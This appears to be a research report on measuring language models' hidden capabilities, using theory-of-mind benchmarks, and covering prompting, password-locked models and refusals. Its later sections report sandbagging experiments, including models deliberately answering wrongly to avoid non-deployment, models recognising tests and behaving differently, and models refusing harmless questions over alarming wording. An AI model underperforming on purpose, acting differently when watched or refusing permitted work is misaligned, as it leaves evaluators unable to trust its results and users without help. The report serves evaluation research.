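GPT-oss-20B's results in the study by Saxena and colleagues show how a preference for one answer could produce a high score. The model scored 100 percent when asked whether the character was aware of the hidden fact, where the correct answer is always "no". It scored 3.1 percent on the judgment question, where the correct answer is always "reasonable". A model that always chose the negative option would score 100 percent on awareness and 0 percent on judgment. The low judgment score could also have another cause, since many models call Mary unreasonable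 for buying moldy chips. But without stories in which the character is aware and the correct answer is "yes", the perfect awareness score is weak evidence that GPT-oss-20B can tell who knows what.

Balanced accuracy corrects for a bias towards one answer. It is the average of a model's accuracy on false-belief items and its accuracy on true-belief items, with equal weight given to each type regardless of how many items the test contains. A model that always answers "unaware" gets 100 percent on false-belief items and 0 percent on true-belief items, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as guessing between two options.

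Here is an invented test with 900 false-belief stories and 100 true-belief stories:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories correct | 450 of 900 (50%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| True-belief stories correct | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Accuracy | 53% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% |

Accuracy rises by 24 points, but only because the model answers "unaware" more often. It has become no better at telling the two kinds of story apart. The instruction raises the share of "unaware" answers from 50 to 80 percent on the false-belief stories and from 20 to 50 percent on the true-belief ones, so the gap between them stays at 30 points.

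Balanced accuracy can still rise without better discrimination if the model starts with a very strong bias. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate bias from discrimination, each story gives the model some amount of evidence that the character is unaware, and the model answers "unaware" when that evidence passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average evidence in the two kinds of story, in standard deviations.

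Suppose d′ is 2 and the threshold for answering "unaware" is so high that the model gets 16 percent of false-belief stories and 99.9 percent of true-belief stories right. An instruction that only lowered the threshold could bring both to 84 percent, raising balanced accuracy from 58 to 84 percent while d′ stayed the same. The model would be more useful, but it could already distinguish the stories before the instruction and had answered "unaware" too rarely. In the invented test above, d′ is about 0.84 both with and without the instruction.

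BigToM, one of the benchmarks on which Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM, has the matched stories that SimpleToM lacks. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues describe it in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The false-belief version adds that Noor doesn't see the swap, and the true-belief version adds that she does. Everything else is the same, including the question about what she believes is in the pitcher. Gandhi and colleagues made 200 sets of stories like this. They also included versions in which only something irrelevant happens, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the latte.

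Gandhi and colleagues give a model credit for a false-belief story only if it also gets the true-belief version right, in which the character sees the change. Otherwise a model could answer that Noor expects oat milk because the model itself missed the swap, not because it understood that Noor had missed it. A model that gives the same answer to both versions gets no credit, and one that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time.

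Gandhi and colleagues' results for GPT-4 contain a partial shift toward one answer. In the hardest kind of question, the story leaves out whether Noor saw the swap, and the model has to infer what she believes from what she does next. If she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher, she presumably thinks it is oat milk. If she goes back to the fridge for more oat milk, she presumably knows about the swap. They tested GPT-4 with and without a worked example from an easier kind of false-belief question.

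With the example, GPT-4's accuracy on the false-belief versions rose from 53 to 85 percent, but on the true-belief versions it fell from 86 to 68. The share of stories where it got both versions right makes it possible to work out the rest of this table, in percent:

| GPT-4's answers to the two versions | Without an example | With a false-belief example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 53 |
| Only the true-belief version right | 46 | 15 |
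| Only the false-belief version right | 13 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 0 |

When GPT-4 gets only one version of a story right, it has given the same answer to both. Without the example, it did this in 59 percent of the stories, usually answering as if the character knew about the change. With the example, it did this in 47 percent, usually answering as if the character didn't know. GPT-4 therefore became somewhat better at using the character's actions, but much of the 32-point gain on false-belief stories came from a change in its default answer. Balanced accuracy rose by only 7 points, from 69.5 to 76.5 percent.

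A tester could check the awareness hint in the same way by writing a true-belief version of each SimpleToM story. Mary might open the can of Pringles and see the mold before walking to the cashier, which would make "report the mold" the better prediction. If the hint raised the score on the original stories and left it unchanged on the new ones, a general leaning toward "unaware" couldn't explain the gain.

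### The same model with two different baselines

An instruction can pass all these checks and still give a different result in another laboratory. Saxena and colleagues ran two of the models that Gu and colleagues had tested, on the same SimpleToM stories and without any help. The scores are in percent:

| Model | Study | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
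| Llama-3.1-8B | Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Gu and colleagues | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 31 points higher than Qwen-2.5-7B on judgment in one study and 48 points lower in the other. Qwen's scores on behavior and judgment each changed by at least as much as the awareness hint raised stronger models' scores on behavior questions. The margins of error are about 3 points or less, so chance can't explain these differences.

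The two groups collected answers differently. Gu and colleagues told the model to respond with just "(A)" or "(B)" and read what it wrote. Saxena and colleagues used a plainer prompt that ended with "Answer:" and scored each option by its log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They took the option with the highest score as the model's answer.

A sum of this kind tends to favor short options, because every extra token lowers the total. Saxena and colleagues don't mention correcting for length. The correct option on judgment questions, "reasonable", is shorter than "not reasonable", and the wrong option on behavior questions often has to mention the hidden problem, which can make it longer. If they scored the full text of each option, a preference for short answers should raise both results. This fits Qwen's scores, which were 25 and 51 points higher than in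 the original study, but Llama's were 10 and 28 points lower, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The Llama models may not have been identical either. Gu and colleagues used a version labeled "Turbo", which suggests it was changed to run faster, and such changes can affect a model's answers. Neither group ran both methods on the same copy of a model, so we can't tell from their papers how much each difference contributed.

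Saxena and colleagues chose log-likelihood scoring to avoid errors in reading a model's written answers. Hua and colleagues blame the same method for much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. Both concerns are reasonable. A program can misread a written answer, but log-likelihood scoring measures probabilities that users never see. It also leaves the model no room to reason before it answers, a particular disadvantage for models trained to do so.

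The setup can even reverse the apparent effect of an instruction. The mental-state reminder that halved Llama-3.1-8B's judgment score in the original study raised it from 26.2 to 34.0 percent in the later one. A tester should therefore never compare a baseline from one paper with an instructed score from another. It also helps to score both prompts in a second way, for example by having the model write an answer as well as comparing the probabilities of the options. If the instruction raises the score under one method and lowers it under the other, the tester can't yet claim that the instruction helps the model.

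## Deciding whether a gain reveals a hidden capability

Suppose a tester adds true-belief stories to SimpleToM, runs control prompts and paraphrases, and finds that the awareness hint still raises GPT-4o's score by about 20 points. The content of the hint must then be responsible, but it could have raised the score in three ways. GPT-4o may have had the ability to reason about Mary's knowledge without using it, or it may have misunderstood the question until the hint made it clear. In both cases, the baseline score was too low. The third possibility is that the hint supplied part of the solution, in which case the higher score overstates GPT-4o's ability.

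The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What else should be true | A test with Mary's story |
|---|---|---|
| The model had the ability but didn't use it spontaneously | It gets each step right when asked about that step alone, and one general sentence helps with many different stories | Ask only whether Mary is aware of the mold |
| The question was ambiguous | Clearer wording helps even if it doesn't mention anyone's knowledge | Add "judge the decision, not how it turned out" |
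| The prompt supplied part of the solution | The gain disappears without that part, and the model follows it even when it is false | Say that Mary knows about the mold, and see whether the model predicts that she will report it |

More than one explanation can be true. On behavior questions, there is good evidence that GPT-4o has an ability it doesn't use, because it nearly always answers the awareness question correctly and "What will Mary do next?" has only one sensible reading. The evidence is less clear on judgment questions. If telling the model to "judge the decision, not how it turned out" raised its scores as much as the awareness hint does, the two meanings of "reasonable" would explain much of why those scores are low.

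### Which prompts can contain the answer

The awareness hint is the same for every story, so it can't include story details such as Mary's can being closed or Emily's neighbor being unable to see into the toolbox. When the correct answers vary from story to story, a model that improves with a fixed hint has to work out each answer itself. SimpleToM doesn't fully meet this condition because its characters are always unaware.

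A mental-state reminder differs from story to story, so it matters who wrote the answers in it. Both Gu and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues used the model's own earlier answers, so a gain shows that the model can do both steps separately, even though it didn't connect them on its own.

A higher score after a reminder doesn't prove that the model used the reminder. GPT-3.5's reminders were correct in only 36.5 percent of the stories. If it had followed every reminder, it would have scored 36.5 percent on both behavior and judgment. It scored 12.2 percent on behavior, so it must have answered wrongly in at least two-thirds of the stories where the reminder was right. On judgment it rose from 29.1 to 53.0 percent, well above what following the reminders would produce. The reminder probably just disrupted its usual answers and left it close to guessing.

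A worked example contains the answer to a different question, but it can reveal a lot about the answer to the scored question if both use the same story. An example about a secondhand car reveals little about the answer to a question about Mary.

### Comparing reminders, examples and training

Saxena and colleagues compare two hypotheses about why models recognize what a character knows but don't use it to make predictions. The capacity-limitation hypothesis is that the models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from "Mary doesn't know" to a prediction. The latent-competence hypothesis is that they have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it consistently.

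The study used three benchmarks besides SimpleToM. Hi-ToM has questions with up to four levels of beliefs about beliefs. OpenToM has questions about characters' attitudes and about what follows from their beliefs. DynToM has questions about how two people's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions change over five scenes.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B with several kinds of help, including reminders, worked examples and a method called Belief-State Test-Time Training. Before each scored question, this method adds a small set of adjustable parameters to the model and trains them for three steps on one to four other questions with their correct answers. It then discards the changes and starts again for the next question.

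These are the results on SimpleToM, in percent. Each worked example and each round of training used one answered behavior question about another story from the same group.

| Help | Llama, behavior / judgment | Qwen, behavior / judgment | GPT-oss, behavior / judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 / 26.2 | 50.7 / 74.0 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Reminder | 63.2 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 85.4 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Worked example | 66.0 / 14.0 | 60.5 / 45.4 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
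| Training | 37.1 / 26.4 | 55.0 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and training | 69.7 / 33.7 | 66.4 / 86.4 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

The reminder and training together raised Llama's behavior score by 40.8 points, and the reminder alone raised it by 34.3. Llama had answered 99.4 percent of the awareness questions correctly, so nearly all its reminders were true. These results support latent competence, since Llama already had the fact and could often use it once it was in the prompt. But a capacity limitation could explain why Llama still got more than a third of the behavior questions wrong with the right fact directly above them.

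The judgment questions give much weaker evidence of hidden capability. The worked example roughly halved Llama's score on them and lowered Qwen's by almost 29 points, perhaps because a solved behavior question is a poor guide to answering a judgment question. GPT-oss improved with every kind of help, but its best judgment score was 26.8 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Averaging over all three kinds of question would hide Llama's drop, because its overall score rose with the worked example.

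### Examples about the same story

Saxena and colleagues also gave the models examples from other groups of stories. Comparing the scores with those from the original examples shows how much of a gain could have come from information about the story itself. The table gives overall accuracy in percent for the two models that gained most from examples.

| Benchmark and model | No help | Related examples | Unrelated examples |
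|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, Llama | 51.5 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| SimpleToM, Qwen | 69.4 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| Hi-ToM, Llama | 41.4 | 60.3 | 42.5 |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen | 40.7 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
| OpenToM, Llama | 42.5 | 56.4 | 48.5 |
| OpenToM, Qwen | 40.5 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| DynToM, Llama | 19.7 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| DynToM, Qwen | 35.7 | 39.9 | 39.2 |

On Hi-ToM, Llama gained 18.9 points from related examples, which are other questions about the same story, and only 1.1 from unrelated ones. If a related example shows that Anne thinks the marble is in the box, that's often also the answer to where Sally thinks Anne thinks it is. Qwen's gain on OpenToM similarly fell from almost 20 points to less than 2 when the examples were unrelated. So most of the improvement on these two benchmarks is weak evidence of a hidden capability. Saxena and colleagues count it as support for recoverable performance, though they acknowledge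 that related examples may contain facts relevant to the scored question.

On DynToM, by contrast, Llama kept 10.7 points of its 12.9-point gain with unrelated examples. Those examples can't have given away the answers, but they may have shown Llama how to choose among seven or eight long options, which isn't the same as understanding how people's beliefs change. GPT-oss did better on SimpleToM with unrelated examples than with related ones, and its judgment score reached 42.2 percent. Saxena and colleagues note that they haven't ruled out a shift toward whichever kind of answer the examples favored.

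When Saxena and colleagues trained the models to predict the text of the stories, without any answers, scores on Hi-ToM didn't improve. Training on answered questions raised scores by 13.0 points for Llama and 14.7 for GPT-oss. The answers clearly produced the gain, but on Hi-ToM they were answers about the story the model was about to be tested on.

### When the right facts aren't enough

In one DynToM example, Henry, a business analyst, notices suspicious activity in a hotel lobby. The guests turn out to be on a scavenger hunt. Then a colleague reports thefts, and Henry catches a member of staff altering the inventory records. The model has to say what Henry believed in the first scene and how his beliefs changed across all five scenes.

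For the questions about change, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of each character's belief, emotion, intention and action in every scene, using the benchmark's correct answers. This is much more help than a reminder of the model's own answer. If the models had failed only because they couldn't work out these states, the table should have eliminated most of their errors.

Providing the table hardly helped. Overall accuracy rose from 35.7 to 42.2 percent for Qwen, from 19.7 to 22.0 for Llama and from 13.0 to 14.5 for GPT-oss. Guessing would give about 14 percent. These figures include the simpler questions, which didn't come with the table, so the effect on questions about change was probably somewhat larger.

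This looks like a capacity limitation, since the models had the facts and still couldn't say how those facts changed. But the models may have had trouble reading the table or matching it to one of eight options, and GPT-oss, which normally reasons at length, had to answer without writing anything first. Saxena and colleagues therefore leave the capacity-limitation hypothesis unresolved. They argue that when a model recovers with help, this shows that the baseline understated what it could achieve, but not that it already had all the knowledge it needed. When a model still fails, they argue, this shows the limits of the help rather than of the model.

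### Latent competence or fragility?

Gu and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from similar results. They call reminders "fragile band-aids with limited scope" because the reminders raised judgment scores much less than behavior scores. They think models haven't yet learned to reason from what people know to what they do, and they attribute the low judgment scores to "fundamental flaws" rather than the wording of the question.

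"Fragility" describes GPT-4o better than "fundamental flaws," which seems too strong. The model's judgment score rose from 15.3 to 86.7 percent when it was given room to reason and a sentence that contained no facts about any story, so it must have been able to produce the right answers. But a person who works out that Mary doesn't know about the mold usually doesn't need a separate instruction to consider that when judging her.

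The two groups disagree less than their language suggests. Gu and colleagues write that models can't *independently and reliably* apply theory of mind, and Saxena and colleagues agree that models may reliably do considerably less in practice than they can with help. Both would expect an assistant to make mistakes about Mary if nobody told it to consider what she knows. They disagree about whether the assistant has the ability and fails to use it, or has only parts of it and needs the prompt to connect them. Studying models whose abilities are known in advance can help distinguish these explanations.

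### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody can check whether an ability was there before the prompt brought it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this problem by using models trained to show certain skills when a password appears in the prompt and to perform like a much weaker model when it doesn't. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can see which methods recover it without the password.

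Unlike a reminder, the password contains no information about the task, so when it turns a poor score into a good one, the prompt can't have supplied any of the solution. A tester who doesn't know the password sees only the poor score, and trying more ordinary prompts may never reveal that the model can do better.

Training is much more effective. Training on a small number of high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden skills, even when the demonstrations covered a narrower range of tasks than the skills did. Reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, often worked too, though less reliably. It can be used when nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can judge the model's answers.

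The result about narrow demonstrations suggests a test for SimpleToM. A tester could train a model on a handful of solved stories about secondhand sales, then test it on stories about locked phones and hospital visits. A large improvement on those topics would be hard to explain unless the model already had most of the ability. The training set would also need true-belief stories.

A model deliberately trained to hide a skill may be easier to unlock than one that fails for ordinary reasons, because the skill is intact and a single trained behavior suppresses it. GPT-4o's failure with the snake in the toolbox may come from weakness at several steps, and the researchers warn that their locked models differ from models that fail naturally.

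### How little training is enough

Training can teach an ability as well as reveal one, so a higher score after training does not by itself show that the ability was hidden. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that both improve with more data. It proposes telling them apart by measuring, in bits, how much information about the task the training stores in the model. Training should store little new information if it reveals an ability and more if it teaches one.

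*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts how many of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have to change to improve its performance. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a model with only its initial training and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

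At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes, about as much space as two or three short sentences. That's too little to hold a new mathematical or social skill, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. But those parameters may have made a fairly trivial change. Some of the gap between a freshly trained model and a fine-tuned one comes from how they present answers, so a model can gain many points by answering in the right format, without revealing any deeper ability.

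The same reasoning applies to Llama's training on SimpleToM. Its behavior score rose by 8 points after three training steps on a single two-option question, whose correct answer contains at most one bit of information. A model can't learn how knowledge affects behavior from one bit, but it can learn which kind of option to prefer, and in SimpleToM the correct option is always the action of someone who lacks the relevant knowledge.

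### Signs of an ability inside the model

Researchers can also look for an ability in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Slobodkin and colleagues found signs in the activations that a question had no answer, even when the model went on to answer it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example, in which added text brings out something the model otherwise denies.

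Researchers found a pattern of activations associated with a concept such as bread or death. They added this pattern to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The earlier text was fixed in advance, so the model couldn't infer the injection from odd wording in its own replies. It could answer correctly only by using traces of the pattern left from the first part.

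With a plain description of the procedure, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier internal states, and the summary of a research paper on the subject. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection but only to 0.8 percent without one.

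The document was the same in every trial, so it couldn't reveal whether an injection had happened. It also didn't make the model say "yes" indiscriminately. Neither response bias nor help with the solution explains this gain, so it is clearer evidence of a hidden capability than anything from SimpleToM.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had to answer at that point. After an injection, "yes" became very likely around layer 60 of 64, then much less likely in the last two or three layers. The model seems to have carried a signal that its last layers suppressed. The researchers suggest that later training may have taught models to deny having access to their own internal states, but they didn't test this.

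The signal also contained some information about which concept was injected. When the model had to choose from nine concepts, it identified "programming" and "death" in most trials but never "cats" or "bread". With the most favorable prompt, its choices conveyed 1.66 bits about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17.

This still doesn't prove that the model recognizes an injection, because the concept may linger and influence later answers. Other researchers have argued this, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that they can't rule it out in general. Injections also changed answers by up to 26 points on some unrelated questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

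An internal signal shows that information is present but not that the model can use it for the task. In SimpleToM, GPT-4o's answer to the awareness question already shows that it can represent Mary's ignorance. If a researcher found that ignorance in the model's activations while it predicted that she would report the mold, the researcher would learn where the failure happens but not whether the model has the complete ability.

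### What counts as having the capability

Whether GPT-4o has a hidden ability to predict Mary's behavior also depends on what "having" an ability means. According to Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. The awareness hint could be a way of getting GPT-4o to try. With the hint and room to reason, it predicted behavior correctly in 87.4 percent of stories, so on this account it probably has the capability. But it's hard to say what trying means here. Without the hint, GPT-4o was presumably also trying to answer correctly, and it wrote several careful paragraphs about the snake before giving the wrong answer. It didn't consider the neighbor's knowledge, and a critic could say that knowing when to do this is part of the ability.

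Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from cognitive science between failures caused by superficial features of a test and failures caused by a lack of underlying ability. He recommends comparing people and machines under similar conditions. SimpleToM meets that standard fairly well, because people answered the same questions without the hint. Their accuracy fell much less than the models' did, so the models' need for a hint reflects a real difference from people, not just an unfair test, even if the models can make each inference separately.

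In 2024, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warned against assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails, because something incidental to the ability may have caused the failure. They also warned against dismissing a success because the model reached it in a way people wouldn't. On this view, GPT-4o shouldn't lose credit just because it writes out who knows what before it judges Mary. Whether it should lose credit for needing the hint depends on whether noticing that her knowledge matters is incidental to theory of mind. It is incidental if we want to know whether the model can draw the inference, but not if we want to know whether it understands people in ordinary situations, where nobody points out that knowledge matters.

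Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank reported in the same year that smaller models lose more than larger ones when a test adds demands unrelated to the ability being tested. If such demands were the main reason SimpleToM's behavior question is hard, a reminder should help smaller models most. In the Llama family, which offers the clearest comparison, the reminder raised the behavior score by 31 points for the 405-billion-parameter model but only 21 for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the smaller model started much lower and had more room to improve. About 12 percent of the smaller model's reminders were false, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, using the fact seems to be hard for a small model even with a reminder.

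*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across many similar items under stated conditions, rather than as a single score. This is the most practical of these definitions for a tester, who can describe what GPT-4o does under each condition without deciding whether it "really" has theory of mind. GPT-4o reliably infers what people know when asked. It usually predicts their behavior when told to consider what they know, but doesn't reliably do so without that instruction.

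### When no prompt helps

One convincing success is enough to show that a model can do something. Failures can't prove that it lacks the ability, however many there are, because there are always prompts the tester hasn't tried. Password-locked models demonstrate this most clearly, since they have the ability but fail on many different prompts that don't include the password.

Sometimes a model fails to show an ability just because nobody asked for it. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found none in which divine intervention or unexplained luck solved the problem. When he asked for such solutions directly, the models gave examples in 80 to 87 percent of attempts. He classified all the responses himself, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the absence of such solutions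 from the 300 texts clearly doesn't mean the models were unable to write them.

The same text can also help one model and harm another. The document about introspection that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Qwen's best result, 84 percent, came from a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient", with meaningless filler text in place of the document. A tester who tried only accurate, detailed explanations would have missed that result.

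Two methods that have little or no effect separately can raise a score much more when combined. On Hi-ToM, test-time training alone left Qwen-2.5-7B's score unchanged at 40.7 percent, and a prompt telling the model to keep track of beliefs raised it to only 43.8 percent. Using both raised it to 53.7 percent.

Weak results are poor evidence that a model lacks an ability if the tester didn't give the method a fair chance, as happened with two of Saxena and colleagues' prompts. Their version of SimToM left the original story in the second prompt, although the method works by hiding it. Their chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but they scored the answer options directly, apparently without letting the model write any reasoning first.

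Failures can still make it more likely that a model lacks the ability. The case is stronger if the model also fails when asked about each step separately, if supplying the intermediate facts doesn't help, and if training on good demonstrations barely improves its scores on new items. GPT-oss-20B on DynToM meets some of these conditions, since its scores stayed close to chance with reasoning prompts, examples, training and a table of correct mental states. An obvious next step would be to let it reason at length before answering. If it still scored around 14 percent, a tester could reasonably report that GPT-oss-20B probably can't do the task, and should list the methods that failed so that others can try different ones.

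## When naming the ability lowers the score

An ability instruction can also lower a score. Suppose a tester puts "this question tests how well you can manipulate people" above the story about Mary and the moldy chips. The question is as harmless as before, but the model may refuse to answer because the description sounds dangerous. It may also answer wrongly on purpose if something in the prompt gives it a reason to want a low score. (Some falls have neither cause, such as the drop in Llama-3.1-8B's judgment score after a reminder.)

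Refusals are easy to see in the replies, but a program that only looks for "(A)" or "(B)" marks them wrong. Deliberate wrong answers look like any other wrong answers, so the main sign of them is a score that drops only on the subject named in the prompt.

### Refusals counted as errors

A single alarming word can make some models refuse a harmless question. *aiXamine* (2025), a service for testing model safety, checks for this with questions such as "how to kill a Python process", which is about closing a program.

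In tests of dangerous capabilities, refusals can hide much of what a model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both a raw score and a score that counts refusals as correct for each of several biology tests. The table shows three of these tests, in percent. The middle column is calculated from the two scores, assuming that refusals earned no credit in the raw score. The thresholds come from experts' scores.

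| Test | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |

Astra refused or only partly answered about 27 percent of the questions on the test of tacit knowledge, and whether it passes the threshold depends on how those replies are counted. A reader who saw only the raw score would conclude that Astra knows less than the experts.

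Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit, but it can overstate ability, since a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to its safety training, not to greater ability.

These refusals were responses to the questions themselves. OpenAI doesn't report how Astra answers the same questions under a different description, so the scores show how much refusals can affect results, but not how many refusals result from naming the ability being tested.

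Other benchmarks treat refusals differently. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong so that a model can't improve its accuracy by skipping hard questions, which makes sense for an exam. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) leaves them out of the pass rate and reports them separately, distinguishing refusals by the model from blocks by its provider. Leaving refusals out can also distort the score, because if a model refuses mostly the hardest questions, its accuracy on the rest will look too good.

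Even identifying refusals takes some care. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people reviewed 500 responses that a judge model had labeled as refusals and found substantive answers in 136 of them. Testers should therefore read a sample of the supposed refusals before drawing conclusions from the count.

A low score caused by refusals supports only the conclusion that ordinary users won't get much help from this version of the model. The model may still have the knowledge, and someone who gets around the refusals could use it. Fine-tuning can also often recover an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

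A high refusal rate isn't good evidence of safety either. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts and measured how well their refusals separated dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but barely separated the two. Grok 4.20 separated them better than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't had the training that makes models refuse. *Sandbagging*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of 1,000 test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. The 597 transcripts on biology came from a helpful-only version, because refusals are more likely to lower scores in that subject.

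### Underperforming on purpose

In the best-known experiment on sandbagging, from 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus a system prompt that told them to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the models' scores on dangerous subjects fell while their general performance held up. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, explains that the same models readily gave the right answers under control instructions.

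Scores dropped only in the named subject, which was the pattern to look for. But the models were following an instruction, so the experiment showed that they could underperform selectively. It did not show whether they would do so without being told.

Later that year, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave models a reason to underperform instead of an instruction to do so. A model was given the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics research, along with information that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of the test questions right. It scored lower than it did without the information about deployment, and its chain of thought included an explicit statement that it needed to underperform. Apollo reported this behavior in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and o1.

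That is closer to a choice, although the testers supplied both the goal and the threat to it. The consequence of a high score gave the model a reason to underperform, even if it did not see mathematics as dangerous. So whether an ability sounds harmless or dangerous does not determine whether a model has a reason to underperform on it.

Those models are all old now, but newer ones can do the same when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment that asked models to reach set levels of accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Models that followed instructions better were also more prone to underperform on request. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that telling GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform lowered their accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. But GPT-5.6 Sol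 showed no underperformance on a set of programming tasks, even with the instruction.

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to this report's subject. The study tested Kimi K2.6 on ordinary data-analysis questions, either plain or with a note saying that the questions were a stand-in for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi deliberately underperformed on none of the plain questions and on 43 percent of those with the note.

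Kimi did this under instructions from Haroen and colleagues to act as a model with a hidden goal. They had first looked for models that would hide such behavior from evaluators without instructions, but none of 13 open models did so reliably. Those trials gave models a chance to misbehave and didn't measure their ability. The note also combined a dangerous name with a bad consequence, so the name alone may have had little effect.

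Kimi's reasoning suggests that belief in the note made most of the difference. The model almost always underperformed in the 42 percent of runs where it accepted the note's claim about the test, and rarely did in the half where it doubted the claim. After Haroen and colleagues trained it on documents that supported the note, it underperformed on 96 percent of the questions. When an alarming description doesn't change the score, the model may not believe the description.

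Testers have tried to recognize deliberate errors from the answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from the tests psychologists use to detect faked memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about the level of guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and avoids them. But when the small models in that study were told to underperform, they favored certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding right answers. The study of option order found that Llama-3-8B answered E or F 58 percent of the time.

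Whether a model scores above or below chance doesn't settle whether it is concealing ability. GPT-4o scored far below chance on SimpleToM's judgment questions, and nothing suggests that it was trying to fail. If OpenAI had published only the 68.9 percent on WMDP, which is well above chance, nobody could have told from that number that the models could score 16 points higher.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, distorts a safety conclusion more than refusals do. The tester can see that a refusal leaves the score incomplete, but a deliberate wrong answer makes the model look incapable of something it can do again as soon as it has no reason to hide the ability. Developers therefore look for sandbagging directly. According to a LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for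 sandbagging and refusals, including some from a helpful-only version of the tested model.

### Recognizing a test that nobody announced

In all of these experiments, the prompt told the model something about the test or its consequences. A model can also work out that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines this as the capability to distinguish a test from real use, separate from the tendency to act on that knowledge. It cites an earlier set of 1,000 transcripts on which frontier models scored up to 0.83 at making this distinction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools, they scored up to 0.95.

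A model can recognize that it is being tested, or be told so, without learning that the answer about Mary depends on what she knows. The awareness hint can help even a model that never considers whether it is being tested.

There is good evidence that models can behave differently in safety tests when they recognize that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. The bias fell greatly, and almost all the models mentioned testing more often in their reasoning. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, and in 50.6 percent at the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehavior it saw as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

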